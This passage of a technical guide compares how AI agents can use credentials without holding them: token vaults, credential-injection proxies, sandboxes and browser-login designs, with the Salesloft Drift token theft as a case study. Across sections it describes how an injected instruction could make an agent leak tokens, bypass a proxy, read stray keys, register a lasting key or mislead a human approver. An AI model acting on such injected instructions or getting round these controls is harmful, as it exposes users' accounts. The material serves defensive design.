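3. The tool's code sends Auth0 her Auth0 token and names the connection it wants, in this case Google.
4. Auth0 checks the request. If the stored access token has expired, Auth0 uses the refresh token to get a new one from Google.
5. Auth0 sends the access token to the tool's code, which searches Gmail and gives the agent the results.

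Steps 3 to 5 use the token exchange described earlier and don't require Mara to do anything. If she withdraws her consent, Auth0 refuses further requests for that connection until she consents again.

The developer should also keep the Auth0 token out of the agent runtime because, although Google would reject it, Auth0 will exchange it for a token that Google accepts. That token has whatever scopes the developer set for the connection, which can allow more than the task requires, despite Auth0's claim that the agent "gets just enough access to complete the task". Gmail, for example, has no scope that covers only invoices. Token Vault also doesn't prompt Mara to approve individual actions, so Auth0 tells developers to combine it with a separate approval service.

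### When the user is offline

At three in the morning, Mara may have no login session for the application to use. Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker* describes an early-access feature for this case. A background program, the worker, has its own private key or certificate. It signs a statement that identifies the worker, the user and the connection. Auth0 checks the signature and returns a short-lived access token.

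This removes a safeguard. When Mara is logged in, the application needs something from her session to get her Google token. The worker only has to name her, so a thief with the worker's key could also get other customers' tokens by naming them.

Auth0 limits each worker credential to five connections and 20 scopes, and rejects any request it has seen before. Developers can also restrict the worker to certain network addresses. The limits Auth0 describes apply to connections and scopes rather than users, although it concludes that a thief would not get every user's data. Gmail is a single connection, so a worker that serves 5,000 customers could presumably ask for access to all 5,000 mailboxes. A developer could reduce this risk by having a separate program hold the key and request tokens only for customers with a job due that night. The worker must also state a business purpose for each request,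 which helps investigators afterwards, but a manipulated agent can supply a plausible one.

*Delegated Refresh Tokens for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Zhu and Berg, 2026) proposes that the account provider issue a separate refresh token for each long job. The token would work only for the application that requested it, would identify both the user and the agent, and would have a fixed maximum lifetime. The application would have to revoke it when the job ended. This design would suit a search through last year's invoices better than the daily recording of new ones, which never ends. But the application doesn't tell the provider which job a token is for, so the provider can't check that the application uses each token for only one job.

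### Who receives the token

In the simplest arrangement, the vault sends the access token to the agent runtime, where code written by the model can use it. This protects the refresh token, but an injected instruction can still make the agent leak the access token.

The vault can instead release the token only to trusted tool code. In Auth0's sample calendar tool, the model supplies a date, and a function fetches the token, calls Google and returns the events. The token never enters the model's context, but the function runs in the same application as the agent. If the agent can run commands there, it may be able to read the token from memory or call the function that fetches it, so trusted tool code has to run outside the agent runtime.

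In *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, Lynch and Panchal put the tool code in a separate MCP server. The agent sends this server a token that identifies both the user and the agent. The server uses the token to log in to HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for secrets, and get a temporary database password. It then runs the query and returns only the result to the agent.

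The server logs in to Vault with the same token the agent sent it, so if that token is in the runtime and the agent can reach Vault over the network, a manipulated agent could log in and collect the password itself. The developer should block the agent's network access to Vault or give the server its own login. The token can also carry more permissions than were requested. In the printed example, a request for permission to read products returns a token that can also write and delete them.

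The vault can also keep the token and give the agent an *opaque handle*, a reference that reveals nothing about the stored credential. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes putting the handle in a signed permission that lists the operations the agent may request. In one example, the agent may read files from a single folder up to ten times. The server checks each request against the permission, makes the call with the stored credential and returns only the response. The permission should last 15 minutes and may never last more than an hour.

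Trusted tool code and handles both keep Google's tokens away from the agent. But a compromised agent can still exfiltrate the responses it receives, so Sweeney goes too far in claiming that it has nothing to exfiltrate. If the agent searches Mara's mail, the responses can include password-reset links.

### How long a stolen token works

Suppose Google issues an access token at 9:00 that lasts 60 minutes, and an attacker steals it at 9:10. The attacker can use it for 50 minutes. Copying all 40,000 messages in that time would mean fetching about 13 a second, which a program can manage.

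If Mara notices at 9:15 and disconnects the agent, Auth0 refuses the agent's next token request. The token Auth0 has already released may still work for another 45 minutes unless Google revokes it.

A short token lifetime works well against someone who copies a token from a log, but poorly against someone who controls the agent. If the agent can request tokens from the vault, an attacker who controls it can get a new one whenever the last expires. With one-hour tokens, he would need about 60 to keep access over a 60-hour weekend, and the vault would issue them all normally. Shortening the lifetime to five minutes wouldn't stop him, because he would ask more often. His access ends when somebody stops the agent or the vault refuses its requests.

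### CB4A, a proposed credential broker

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, describes a vault that splits the decision to release a token from the release itself. A request would go through these steps:

1. The agent's software gets a *workload identity*, a certificate that an identity service issues to a running program after checking the program and the machine. It lasts an hour by default, so the agent doesn't need a permanent password for the vault.
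2. The agent signs a request that names the service, the action, the scopes and how long it needs them, with a sentence explaining why.
3. A policy component decides whether to allow the request. It approves routine requests automatically and sends unusual ones to a person, who has five minutes to answer by default. The riskiest requests also need that person's security key. The policy component has no access to any stored credential.
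4. A delivery component receives the signed decision, fetches the stored credential, uses it to obtain a short-lived token and erases the credential from memory. It can't approve anything itself.
5. The agent receives the token and calls the service directly.

Hartman calls these short-lived tokens proxy credentials. By default, CB4A puts a working token in the agent runtime. He would protect it with DPoP, but admits that this fails if a thief also steals the agent's key. CB4A also depends on what the account provider offers. The policy component might approve access for 60 seconds, but if Google's tokens last an hour, the delivery component has to either revoke the token early or keep it and make the agent's calls itself. Hartman also permits, but discourages, giving the agent the real long-lived key and revoking it afterwards. This contradicts his abstract, where he says that agents never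 hold such credentials.

Splitting the vault into a policy component and a delivery component limits what an intruder can take. Someone who breaks into the policy component can't read the stored credentials. He can approve his own requests, but the delivery component will issue him only short-lived tokens, each recorded in the log.

The appendix lists eleven threats (ten in the abstract), including forged approvals, log tampering, and manipulated agents that combine their permissions. Hartman rates only a break-in at the delivery component as critical. That component must briefly hold the stored credential in memory while it obtains a token, and he sees no way to avoid this.

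He is too confident that a manipulated agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive explanation. His reason is that the policy component doesn't use the explanation, but his design also shows it to the person who approves unusual requests, and that person can be persuaded.

CB4A is an individual draft, meaning that Hartman submitted it to the IETF in his own name. It is not a standard, and by late August 2026 no working group had adopted it. Hartman had published only the first version by then, and it expired on 30 September. The proposals by Sweeney and by Zhu and Berg are also individual drafts, but neither has expired. Developers can borrow ideas from all three but shouldn't expect other companies' software to support them.

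### The Salesloft Drift theft

A vault keeps tokens away from the agent by collecting them in one place, which makes that place worth attacking. In August 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that Salesloft stored for its AI chatbot, Drift. Companies put Drift on their websites, and the tokens connected it to their other services, especially Salesforce, where they kept customer records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers got into the company's GitHub account between March and June, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. In its later summary of the investigation by the security firm Mandiant, Salesloft added that the attackers had used GitHub personal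 access tokens to search for secrets, but did not explain how they obtained those tokens.

The attackers stole Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large numbers of records and searched them for passwords and cloud keys that customers had pasted in, so one set of stolen credentials led to others. Larsen said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

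On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a few mailboxes hosted by Google. This is the closest parallel to Mara's situation. Elastic, a software company, found that the theft had exposed one of its email accounts but not its Salesforce data. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't use them to get into other accounts in the same organization.

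Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect, but its notice didn't mention the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). After confirming on 28 August that the email tokens had been stolen, Google revoked them and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

If the attackers had stolen only one set of access tokens that expired after an hour, they could not have kept using them from 8 to 18 August, so they presumably had refresh tokens, longer-lived access tokens or a continuing way to get new tokens. They did not need to manipulate the chatbot, so keeping the tokens out of the model's context, as this section recommends, would have made no difference.

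Drift was an application that stored its own customers' tokens, not a dedicated vault, so companies that sell vaults can fairly cite the break-in as a reason not to build your own store. But a vendor's vault holds tokens for many applications, so a similar break-in there could affect far more people.

### Making a break-in less damaging

A vault can encrypt each user's refresh token with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. Someone who copies the database then can't use the tokens, and someone who also obtains one key can read only one user's token. This helps much less against an intruder who controls the running vault. If an agent works at night, the vault must be able to decrypt Mara's token while she sleeps, and the intruder can make it do the same. A key that only Mara's device can unlock would prevent this, as a later section explains, but the agent would then have to wait for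 her to unlock it.

Isolation would have been more useful at Salesloft, where attackers could get from the code repositories to the tokens. During the clean-up, the company replaced secrets it found in code and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub. It already kept Drift separate from its main product, and Mandiant found no sign that the attackers had done more than look around in the main product. A vault can separate its customers in a similar way, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the others. Hartman would also deny the agent any network connection to the store.

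Short lifetimes help most when they apply to the stored grants as well as the released tokens. If Mara stops using the agent in March, a thief who breaks into the vault in August should not find her refresh token. The vault could delete grants that go unused for a few months, though some customers would then have to log in again.

Monitoring could have shortened the 12 days. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses. Of the 20 suspicious addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, it would have blocked requests from those addresses. The account provider has to enforce this rule. Auth0's address restriction limits who can request a token from the vault, but it doesn't stop someone from using a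 released token at Google.

Hartman suggests two more alarms. The vault can store fake credentials that no legitimate program would use, so any attempt to use one reveals an intruder. It can also compare its records with the provider's logs. If Google recorded a search of Mara's mailbox when the vault had no token out for her, somebody probably stole one.

The response to a breach depends on whether the vault stored OAuth tokens or API keys. Salesloft cancelled the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing Drift's own client keys. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, so they had to revoke those keys themselves at the other service. If a provider offers both OAuth and API keys, the developer should store an OAuth grant.

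## Proxies that add the credential outside the agent

Some providers offer only API keys, and many command-line tools read one from their environment. A credential proxy lets an agent use the key without receiving it. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key before forwarding the request to the provider. The same method works for OAuth access tokens, so a developer can also put a proxy between an agent and a token vault.

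### One request through the proxy

Suppose Mara keeps her bookkeeping in a private GitHub repository, `mara/invoices`, and wants the agent to open an issue there whenever an invoice looks wrong. Her GitHub token also opens `mara/clients`, where she keeps contracts. fnox, an open-source tool for managing secrets, includes a credential proxy. In the format that fnox's *Credential proxy* documents, the rule for her agent could look like this:

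```toml
[[proxy.rules]]
secret = "GITHUB_TOKEN"
domain = "api.github.com"
header = "authorization"
methods = ["GET", "POST"]
paths = ["/repos/mara/invoices/**"]
```

A request then goes through these steps:

1. fnox starts the agent with a made-up value in `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the variable where GitHub's tools look for a token. It also sets `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tells programs to send their web traffic to the proxy.
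2. The agent's code asks the proxy for a connection to `api.github.com`. If no rule covers that host, the proxy refuses.
3. The proxy answers in GitHub's place with a certificate it has just created for `api.github.com`. The agent's code encrypts the request for the proxy, which decrypts it.
4. The proxy compares the method, the path and the position of the placeholder with the rule.
5. It opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, checks GitHub's genuine certificate, and forwards the request with the real token.
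6. GitHub creates the issue and replies. If the reply contains the token, fnox puts the placeholder back before the agent gets it.

Leaving out some routine headers, the agent sends this:

```http
POST /repos/mara/invoices/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4c81

{"title": "Invoice lists three licences instead of two"}
```

GitHub receives this:

```http
POST /repos/mara/invoices/issues HTTP/1.1
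Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer (Mara's real token)

{"title": "Invoice lists three licences instead of two"}
```

Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent request `GET /repos/mara/clients/contents/contracts`. The host and method match the rule, but the path doesn't, so fnox logs the reason and refuses the request before it reaches GitHub. The agent could also send the placeholder to an attacker, but GitHub wouldn't accept it.

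### Why the sandbox has to trust the proxy

HTTPS normally prevents anyone between a program and a website from reading or changing their traffic, but the proxy has to do both to add the token. A program accepts a website's certificate only if an authority it trusts has signed it, and no public authority would sign a certificate for `api.github.com` that belongs to Mara's proxy. The proxy therefore acts as its own certificate authority, and the developer adds that authority to the ones the sandbox trusts so that the agent's code doesn't close the connection. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that the proxy couldn't add the token if it passed the encrypted connection through instead.

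The authority's private key needs as much protection as the token. Someone who stole the key and could redirect the sandbox's traffic could impersonate any website to the agent. fnox holds the key only in memory. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy for the company's Hermes agent that saves the key on the host in a file only its owner can read. In both cases, the sandbox gets the public certificate. Mara's ordinary browser shouldn't trust this authority.

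A developer can avoid the certificate if the agent's software has a setting for the API's address. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one for model calls, so it can send them unencrypted to a local proxy, which makes the HTTPS connection. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which each agent sends its model calls to a neighbouring container, which adds the key and forwards them. This method is simpler, but many programs can't use it because they have the provider's address built in.

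### Tool servers that make the call themselves

The agent can also call a tool such as `find_invoice(supplier, year)` on a server that holds the credential, like the MCP servers and the GitHub executor in earlier sections. This setup doesn't intercept traffic, so the sandbox needs no extra certificate.

A tool server can also enforce limits that a proxy rule can't express. To read an old invoice through a proxy, the agent needs a rule that permits Gmail's path for reading messages. That path contains only a message identifier, and the invoice's identifier isn't known in advance, so the rule has to permit all 40,000 messages. `find_invoice` can limit its search to the supplier's address and return only the attached PDFs.

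Somebody has to write and maintain every operation that a tool server offers. A proxy works with any program that sends its key in a header, including tools that weren't designed for agents. This makes proxies attractive for coding agents, which may use dozens of tools in an afternoon. For an assistant with three known tasks, a tool server is probably worth the extra work.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker between the two. The agent requests a handle that covers a particular method, host and path, and can also limit the structure of the request body. The broker accepts the handle only from the session that requested it. To prevent replays, the broker checks the sequence number, one-time value and timestamp on each request. It can also limit the number of calls. It adds the credential only after all the checks pass.

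Checking the request body helps with payments, because a path rule can't distinguish 240 euros from 2,400. It's only a partial solution, because CapSeal's schema language can require an amount to be a number but can't set a maximum of 240.

For SSH, the broker logs in to the remote machine and runs the command itself. The developer fixes the host, the user and the start of the command, and limits the number of arguments. The broker also compares the remote machine's key with one stored in advance. Jin and colleagues chose this design over a service that signs login requests for the agent, such as the one Docker offers, because limits on such a service are hard to enforce.

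### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a hosted service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, the service's first design put the model loop, the code Claude wrote and the credentials in one container. An attacker who injected an instruction therefore only had to get Claude to read its environment to reach the credentials. Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but thought this relied too much on guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them.

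The model loop now runs outside the container, and nothing in the container can reach the credentials. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a session token. The proxy fetches the matching OAuth token from a vault and uses it to call the outside service. The program that runs the model loop never receives the OAuth token either.

The arrangement for git is less clear. Anthropic uses a repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then attaches the token to the copy's connection with the original so that Claude can fetch and publish changes. Git ordinarily stores connection details in a settings file that any program in the sandbox can read. Anthropic writes that the agent never handles the token, but doesn't explain what keeps the token out of that file. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki concludes that the design rules out token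 theft by prompt injection. The conclusion relies on Anthropic's description, and a test of the sandbox would be more convincing.

Anthropic has since added three options:

- Since May 2026, customers can run the sandbox on their own systems or with a provider such as Cloudflare or Vercel, according to that month's instalment of Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The model loop stays with Anthropic. Vercel's firewall can add credentials to traffic as it leaves the sandbox.
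- MCP tunnels, announced in the same post, connect Claude to MCP servers inside a company's private network.
- Since June, the vault can also provide placeholders for command-line tools, as the next instalment of Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains. The sandbox gets a placeholder in an environment variable, and Anthropic adds the real key on requests to hosts the developer has approved.

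### What an MCP tunnel does

Suppose one of Mara's clients is a company whose accounting database can only be reached from its own network. The company can put an MCP server in front of the database and install two more programs. One keeps an outbound connection open to Cloudflare, so the company doesn't have to let in connections from the internet. Anthropic sends MCP requests through that connection. The other program decrypts each request and passes it to the right server, as the diagram in Anthropic's *Architecture and components* shows. Only the company has the private keys, so Cloudflare can't read the requests, though it can see their timing and size.

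Anthropic calls the decrypting program a proxy, but it doesn't add credentials. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, the tunnel carries requests without logging in to the MCP server, which should still require OAuth. The database password stays with the MCP server inside the company, while the token that lets Claude use the server can stay in Anthropic's vault.

VentureBeat's headline, *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, overstates the tunnels' role, because the vault and the MCP server protect the credentials. As of August 2026, companies on the Claude Enterprise plan could get tunnels only by request, as a research preview, according to Anthropic.

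### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, runs agents on a developer's own computer in small virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel and contains both the model loop and the code it generates, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The keys stay in the host computer's keychain, and a proxy on the host adds them to HTTPS requests. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key only in request headers, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*.

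Docker also runs a gateway on the host for MCP servers. If a developer registers a local MCP server, it runs on the host with the host's permissions, and Docker's *Security model* advises treating it as trusted. Running the server on the host keeps its credential out of the sandbox, but a badly written server could let the agent reach the host.

The designs put their parts in these places:

| Design | Model loop | Generated code | Credential |
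|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's sandbox | Anthropic's vault |
| Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic's servers | Customer's or provider's sandbox | Anthropic's vault or the sandbox provider's firewall |
| MCP tunnel | Anthropic's servers | Whichever sandbox the agent uses | Database password at the company's MCP server, token for that server in the vault |
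| Docker Sandboxes | Virtual machine | Same virtual machine | Host's keychain |
| Claude Code in a container, as in Anthropic's guide | Container | Same container | Proxy outside the container |

If the agent's loop and the generated code run on the same machine, a malicious program can also tamper with the agent's software or memory. Managed Agents makes this tampering harder, but injected text can still steer the model.

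### Traffic and keys outside the proxy's control

Some programs ignore the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting. A program that contacts GitHub directly sends the placeholder, which GitHub rejects. ZenML's *Credential proxy* demonstrates this with a mock service that refuses direct requests because only the proxy can add the credential. An agent that bypasses the proxy doesn't get Mara's token, but it can send her invoices to any server it can reach.

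The remedy is to block every route out of the sandbox except the proxy. Anthropic's guide describes a container with no network and a local socket that leads to the proxy. fnox can start the agent in a similar sandbox on Linux and macOS. Docker sends all TCP traffic from its virtual machine through the host, and the proxy adds credentials only to requests from programs that use the proxy settings.

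Developers should also check what the proxy does with requests to hosts that have no rule. fnox refuses them by default. Varlock, a similar tool, lets them through without credentials unless the developer chooses strict mode, according to its *Credential proxy*.

Without a sandbox, an agent running under Mara's user account can read many of the same files as she can, and may be able to bypass the proxy and get the token directly from fnox. Old copies of keys are a problem even inside a sandbox. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found keys in shell start-up files, in settings files that every user could read, and in `.env` files among the agents' work. Docker can protect a project from changes by giving the agent its own copy, but the agent can still read a `.env` file in the original. Developers should move such keys out of the project folder before the agent starts.

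### When the response contains a secret

Some services repeat the request's headers in an error message, or have a test page that returns them. Those headers contain the real token the proxy added, so the response would give it to the agent. A proxy can look for the token in responses and mask it. Docker does this for custom secrets, which a developer sets up for a particular host. It recognizes the original value and several common encodings, and it blocks partial responses and responses compressed in formats it can't read.

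No filter can catch every form of a secret. Docker's filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for live updates, and misses a token that a service splits between two fields. Varlock's skips compressed responses and those over 2 MB. It is safer to send a token only to hosts and paths that don't return it, and to use masking in case one does anyway.

Anthropic's *Credentials* lists headers and request bodies as places where the proxy can replace placeholders. Bodies are riskier, because services store and display much of what they receive in them, and the agent may be able to read the credential later. fnox never changes bodies. If a service accepts its key in a header, the developer should turn off replacement in bodies.

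Requests that create a new credential are harder to handle. Many providers have a call that issues an API key, and OAuth servers return a new access token when an application renews an old one. The proxy can't search the response for a value it has never seen, so the agent would receive a working credential that an attacker could use without the proxy.

For OAuth, Docker's proxy handles the renewal and masks the tokens in the response. But if a *kit*, a package that configures a sandbox, enables the `passthrough` setting, the real tokens enter the sandbox. For other providers, the developer should block the paths that issue keys and, if possible, use a token without permission to create keys.

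Mara's rule is too broad. Its path, `/repos/mara/invoices/**`, includes the repository's access key settings, so if her token has administrator rights, the agent could register a lasting key of its own. The agent only needs to open issues, so she can restrict the rule to `POST` requests to `/repos/mara/invoices/issues`.

### Rules that match only the host

The environment variables in Anthropic's vault can't express Mara's rule, because a developer can list up to 16 hosts for each secret but no paths. Another setting permits the secret on every host the sandbox can reach, which is a poor choice unless the sandbox can reach very few. Docker's documentation likewise shows rules that match hosts and headers, and Docker's built-in GitHub service sends the token to six hosts.

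`api.github.com` serves every repository on GitHub. If the proxy's rule checks only the host, the agent could read `mara/clients` or change anything else Mara's token permits. She can prevent this by creating a GitHub token that works only for `mara/invoices`. This is safer than a path rule because GitHub enforces the limit even if the proxy fails. If a provider doesn't offer narrow tokens, she needs either a tool server or a proxy that checks paths.

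A proxy rule based on paths can only allow or refuse GitHub's whole GraphQL interface, because nearly all requests to it use the same path and carry their details in the body. A tool server can permit one particular query.

Wildcards can make a host rule broader than it looks. Docker's default network policy includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides Google's AI models. The agent can send data to all of these services, but they don't all receive credentials, because Docker has separate rules for those. Docker recommends removing entries the agent doesn't need.

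### Requests the agent has to sign

A proxy can only replace a secret that appears in the request. Amazon's cloud services instead require a signature, which the client calculates from the request and a secret key. If the agent signs with a placeholder key, the signature will be wrong, and the proxy can't correct it by swapping in the real key. Google's service accounts cause a similar problem, because the program signs a statement with a private key to get its access token.

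Nous Research's proxy supports neither method. If a developer uses these services from the sandbox, the real keys are in the sandbox too, and the proxy only displays a warning. A better solution is a proxy that holds the key and signs each request after checking it, or a tool server that makes the whole call. DPoP proofs also need to be signed outside the sandbox in one of these ways.

SSH keys sign login requests too. Docker can forward access to the host's SSH keys into the sandbox, and does so by default for some configurations. As with the forwarding described in the first section, a program in the sandbox can get signatures for any server that accepts the key and that the network policy permits. Developers should turn this off if they don't need it. Otherwise, they could load only a key that gives access to a single repository, or use a broker like CapSeal that runs one approved command.

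Some failures are only inconvenient. fnox and Varlock support only HTTP/1.1 on connections they intercept, so services that need HTTP/2 or WebSockets won't work over those connections. fnox also limits requests and responses to 10 MiB, which might stop Mara from uploading a long scanned contract.

### Taking over the proxy

An attacker who controls the proxy gets every credential the proxy can use. Because the proxy decrypts the traffic, the attacker can also read the invoices and change the replies that reach the agent. The sandbox would accept the changes, since it trusts the proxy's certificates.

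The proxy should therefore run in a separate process or machine that does little else, and hold only the credentials its agents need. Jin and colleagues suggest running the secret-handling parts of CapSeal in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the host's operating system can't read. Their basic design assumes that nobody has taken over the host.

The agent can also affect the host later through files it changes. Docker can run a helper program on the host to fetch a key. If that program is in a folder the agent can write to, the agent could change what the host runs, so Docker tells developers to keep such helpers elsewhere. fnox makes some git settings read-only for the same reason.

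In hosted systems, the credential that starts agents also needs protection. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, anyone with an API key for a Managed Agents workspace can attach any vault in that workspace to a new session. If Mara's developer kept all the customers' vaults in one workspace, someone who stole the key could start an agent and use every customer's connections, even though Anthropic's API never returns the stored tokens. The developer should keep the key out of every sandbox and could divide customers among several workspaces.

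An attacker who obtains both a company's tunnel token and one of its TLS keys could impersonate the company's end of the tunnel and read the MCP requests. Storing the token and keys separately makes it less likely that one break-in exposes both.

### Missing measurements

As of early October 2026, there appear to be no published independent measurements of how much these proxies slow an agent down or how well they resist attack. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal's speed with that of direct access and two other brokers on the same tasks, but they built CapSeal, so someone else should repeat the test.

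Anthropic reports that moving the model loop out of the container cut the typical wait for the first output by about 60%. That gain came from starting containers only when an agent needed one, so it doesn't measure the proxy's effect on the wait.

Isolation may slow an agent down more than replacing a header does. Anthropic estimates in its guide that gVisor, which places an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, makes simple system calls about twice as slow. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower in the worst case. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that records four invoices a day, but it might for one that builds large programs.

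## Websites without a suitable API

Suppose one of Mara's three suppliers stops emailing invoices and posts them on a customer portal instead. The portal has a login page but no API, so the agent can't get a token for it and has to collect the invoices through a browser, as Mara does. South warns that an agent working this way bypasses the authorization checks that providers build into their APIs.

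### What happens after the password

A login to the portal takes four steps:

1. The browser asks for the invoice page. It sends nothing that identifies Mara, so the portal returns the login page.
2. Someone fills in the form, and the browser sends the password:

```http
POST /login HTTP/1.1
Host: portal.supplier.example

email=mara@example.com&password=(Mara's password)
```

3. The portal checks the password, and a one-time code if she uses one. It then creates a *session*, a record that this browser is acting for Mara, and returns a long random value that identifies the record:

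```http
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: /invoices
Set-Cookie: session=9f2c71e0; Max-Age=1209600; Secure; HttpOnly
```

4. The browser stores the value and adds it to every later request:

```http
GET /invoices/2026-09.pdf HTTP/1.1
Host: portal.supplier.example
Cookie: session=9f2c71e0
```

The value (shortened here) is the session cookie. After step 3, it shows the portal that somebody has already entered the password and the one-time code, so a thief who copies the cookie needs neither. This one lasts 1,209,600 seconds, or 14 days. `Secure` restricts it to encrypted connections, and `HttpOnly` keeps scripts on the page from reading it. Neither setting hides the cookie from the browser or from software that controls the browser through its debugging interface.

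Hiding the password is still worthwhile because a thief with only the cookie can't try Mara's password on other websites or log in again after the session ends. But if the cookie is in the agent's runtime, the agent can use it repeatedly during the session. If the browser keeps the cookie elsewhere, the agent can still send requests by clicking. The browser then works like a credential proxy without rules, because it adds Mara's cookie whether the agent is downloading an invoice or changing her address.

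### Logging in to a remote browser

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, can use a cloud browser. When it reaches the portal's login page, it stops and asks Mara to sign in. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, she types her password into a separate form, which sends it directly to the cloud browser. The model doesn't see the password, and ChatGPT doesn't store it. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and Mara can check the website's address herself.

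In an earlier product, now retired, users logged in by taking control of the remote browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the system captured no screenshots while users had control. When the agent resumed, the system stored screenshots of its work, which authorized staff could view for purposes such as investigating abuse. In the current browser, users can still take control when the agent gets stuck.

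With either method, the password passes through a computer that OpenAI runs, and the cookie stays there. Mara has to trust OpenAI with both, even if the model reads neither. The browser keeps her logged in for later tasks until the session expires or she clears the website's data in ChatGPT's settings.

The supplier can recognize this browser. OpenAI signs the browser's requests, and a website can check the signatures against keys that OpenAI publishes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The cookie identifies Mara and the signature identifies ChatGPT, much like the `sub` and `act` claims in a delegated token. The supplier could use this to let ChatGPT download invoices but not change account details. It could also block ChatGPT, as some websites' bot defences already do.

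### Filling the form without showing the password

The password manager 1Password can log Claude in to websites in Mara's own Chrome browser. 1Password describes the process:

1. Claude states which website it needs and can add a reason. 1Password uses this text only to find matching logins and to show Mara what Claude wants.
2. She chooses a login and approves the request in 1Password's desktop app.
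3. The app encrypts the login and sends it to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches the website saved with the login, fills in the form and submits it.
5. If the submission fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again.

Claude can see the login's title, username and website, and whether the attempt worked. The check in step 4 protects against fake login pages, because the extension won't fill in the password on a copy of the portal even if Claude mistakes it for the real one.

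Step 4 also appears to depend on Anthropic's software pausing as agreed. The pause has to cover network requests as well as the screen, because the login request contains the password and, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, Claude can read network requests.

1Password discards its temporary copy of the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most, but neither limit applies to the portal's cookie. 1Password requires approval for each new agent session, but if the portal keeps Mara logged in for 14 days, the agent presumably won't need approval again during that time. 1Password makes no promises about what the agent does once logged in. The feature doesn't support passkeys, and 1Password warns that it may not work on websites that use buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

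Google's password manager can similarly help Gemini, Chrome's own agent, sign in to websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the agent asks the user before signing in and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. The user can let Gemini sign in to a website automatically, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains how to withdraw that permission.

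1Password also works with Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents. 1P_Blake (2025), in *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password*, says that Browserbase can't open the user's vault without approval. This protects Mara's other logins, but the login she approves still has to appear in a page on Browserbase's computer, and the resulting cookie stays in that browser.

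### Using a browser that is already logged in

The easiest option for Mara is to let the agent use Chrome while she is logged in to the portal. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an extension that clicks, types and fills in forms "using your existing logins". Mara doesn't have to give the agent her password, but she is probably also logged in to her email and her bank, and an instruction hidden on the portal could send the agent to either account.

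The extension uses Chrome's debugger permission to control pages and take screenshots. That permission also lets an extension read cookies, including those marked `HttpOnly`, so Anthropic's software determines whether the model receives any. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether the network requests that Claude can read include cookies.

The supplier sees Mara's usual browser and cookie. One of the extension's permissions lets it identify itself, but only to Anthropic's servers. The supplier therefore has no obvious way to tell the agent's clicks from Mara's, and its logs would record the agent's mistaken order as hers.

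Mara could create a separate Chrome profile and log in only to the portal there. The ChatGPT desktop app offers a similar choice between a built-in browser with separate browser data and a Chrome extension that uses the existing profile and its logins, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

The designs compare as follows:

| | ChatGPT's cloud browser | 1Password for Claude | Claude in Chrome with existing logins |
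|---|---|---|---|
| Model can read | Pages, but not the password | Pages and the username, but not the password | Pages and network requests |
| Browser handles | Password and cookie | Password and cookie | All cookies in the profile |
| Company hosting the browser | OpenAI, which has to be trusted with both | None, runs on Mara's computer | None, runs on Mara's computer |
| Session lasts | Until it expires or Mara clears it | Until it expires or Mara logs out | Until it expires or Mara logs out |
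| Supplier sees | Mara's session, signed by ChatGPT | Mara's usual browser | Mara's usual browser |

With the two local designs, Anthropic doesn't host the browser but still receives whatever page content the model reads.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

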